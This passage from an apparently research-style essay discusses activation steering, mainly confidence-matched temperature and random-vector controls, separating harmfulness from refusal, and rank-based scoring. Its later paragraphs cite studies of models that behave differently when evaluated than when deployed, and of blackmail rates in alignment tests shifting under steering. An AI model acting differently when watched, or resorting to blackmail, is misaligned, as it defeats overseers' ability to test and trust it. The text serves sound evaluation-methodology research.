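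The first result is stronger. A direction that only promoted words of refusal should have made "No" more likely, and rescaling cannot move "Certainly" ahead of "No". The second is ambiguous because "No" is also a natural way to begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might have kept the answer at "No" whatever the model's judgement was. In the comments on the forum version of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers says that the steered model sometimes ignores the question and declines to answer if the prompt doesn't prescribe the two answer words.

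*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual model. The difference between harmful and harmless prompts was clearest at layer 9. The change that accompanies refusal grew steadily into the late layers and was nearly orthogonal to that difference throughout.

### Controls

A temperature control tests whether a change in confidence is enough to explain a result. Researchers would measure the average entropy of the steered model's output, find the temperature at which the unsteered model has the same entropy, and compare the behaviour scores. If the scores match, the experiment gives no evidence that steering did more than change confidence. The control is needed even for directions with a clear meaning. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), some directions tracked how surprising the latest token was, and steering along them raised or lowered the output's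 entropy.

The temperature control is very strict on tests with only two answer tokens. If steering lowers the probability of the safe answer from 0.90 to 0.80, a temperature of about 1.6 has the same effect. A separate temperature for each prompt could reproduce every change that keeps the same answer in the lead, so only reversals would be evidence that steering does more than change confidence.

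Unlike changing the temperature, steering disturbs the model's internal computation. Steering random components or directions controls for this disturbance. Researchers usually give random vectors the same length as the steering vector, but vectors of equal length can have very different effects on confidence. It would be better to scale the random vectors until they change the entropy as much as the steering vector does.

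Steering a model along a random direction affects its behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random control direction lowered the rate of social events in a model's stories by 6.6 to 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. Relative to that control, the intended direction moved the rate by 18 to 34 points, so most of its effect was specific to it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random vectors pushed some larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

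Such a control may matter for the inference about evaluation awareness. Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, describes an attempt by the UK's AI Security Institute to replicate Anthropic's method on GLM-5, an open-weight model. Vectors made from unrelated contrasts, such as where a book is placed, changed the model's rate of blackmail as much as vectors designed to suppress evaluation awareness. This shows that the change in behaviour is not enough to support Anthropic's conclusion about Claude, though it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

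Rank-based scores, such as the share of prompts where the top answer changes, rule out pure rescaling without matching entropy, at least for single-token answers. They miss changes in probability that matter when a model samples its text, so researchers should report them alongside probabilities.

Rewording addresses the preference for particular answer words, which ranking does not remove. Reversing the question, shuffling the answer letters or using new labels changes which token expresses the same judgement. Open-ended answers avoid the problem more fully because they have no fixed answer token, though a grader may still respond to their tone.

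Testing a vector on unrelated tasks shows whether it has a general effect that happens to raise the score. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could notice concepts that researchers had injected into its activations. The injections might have just made the model say "yes" more often, or made it less sure of saying "no". To check this, the researchers injected the same vectors while the model answered unrelated questions to which it normally says "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. Such tests should record probabilities as well as greedy answers, or they will miss a change in confidence, as Liga and Yu's check would have.

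### When changing the expression is enough

A developer might reply that if the aim is to stop a deployed chatbot from writing abusive messages, it makes little difference whether steering changed the chatbot's values or only what it writes.

This reply is right when the harm comes entirely from the output, and it can hold even when steering changes only the model's confidence. Suppose a model starts an unsafe response with probability 0.02 and otherwise starts a safe one. Multiplying all logits by 1.25 lowers this probability to about 0.008, which prevents about 12,000 unsafe responses in a million. But sampling at a temperature of 1.25 would exactly cancel the change. On prompts where the unsafe response is already more likely than the safe one, the same multiplication makes it more likely still, for example raising its probability from 0.60 to 0.62. The developer must therefore control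 the sampling settings and test on the kinds of prompts users will send.

The side effects of steering also need to be acceptable. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering matched or exceeded prompting for traits such as personality, but the steered text scored 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for prompting. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used the same model, given an aligned system prompt, to measure how natural the steered replies were. Most of the methods it tested produced their most natural text at the best steering strengths, but one lengthened replies from about 360 to 1,000 tokens under strong steering for compassion.

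The reply is much weaker when people rely on the judgement itself. A model that advises on whether an action is permissible needs to do more than prefer the word "acceptable". An agent that takes many actions may also act on a judgement that steering has left unchanged, in ways that no one has tested. One response, in *HARC* (2026), is to fine-tune models to couple their directions for harmfulness and refusal.

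The reply also doesn't help when steering is used as a test, as in the experiment on evaluation awareness, because the conclusion there is about what causes the behaviour. Researchers can check such a method on a model whose hidden behaviour they already know. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) during evaluations but not in deployment. Adding a steering vector made the model act during an evaluation as it would in deployment, and the researchers could verify this because they had chosen the difference.
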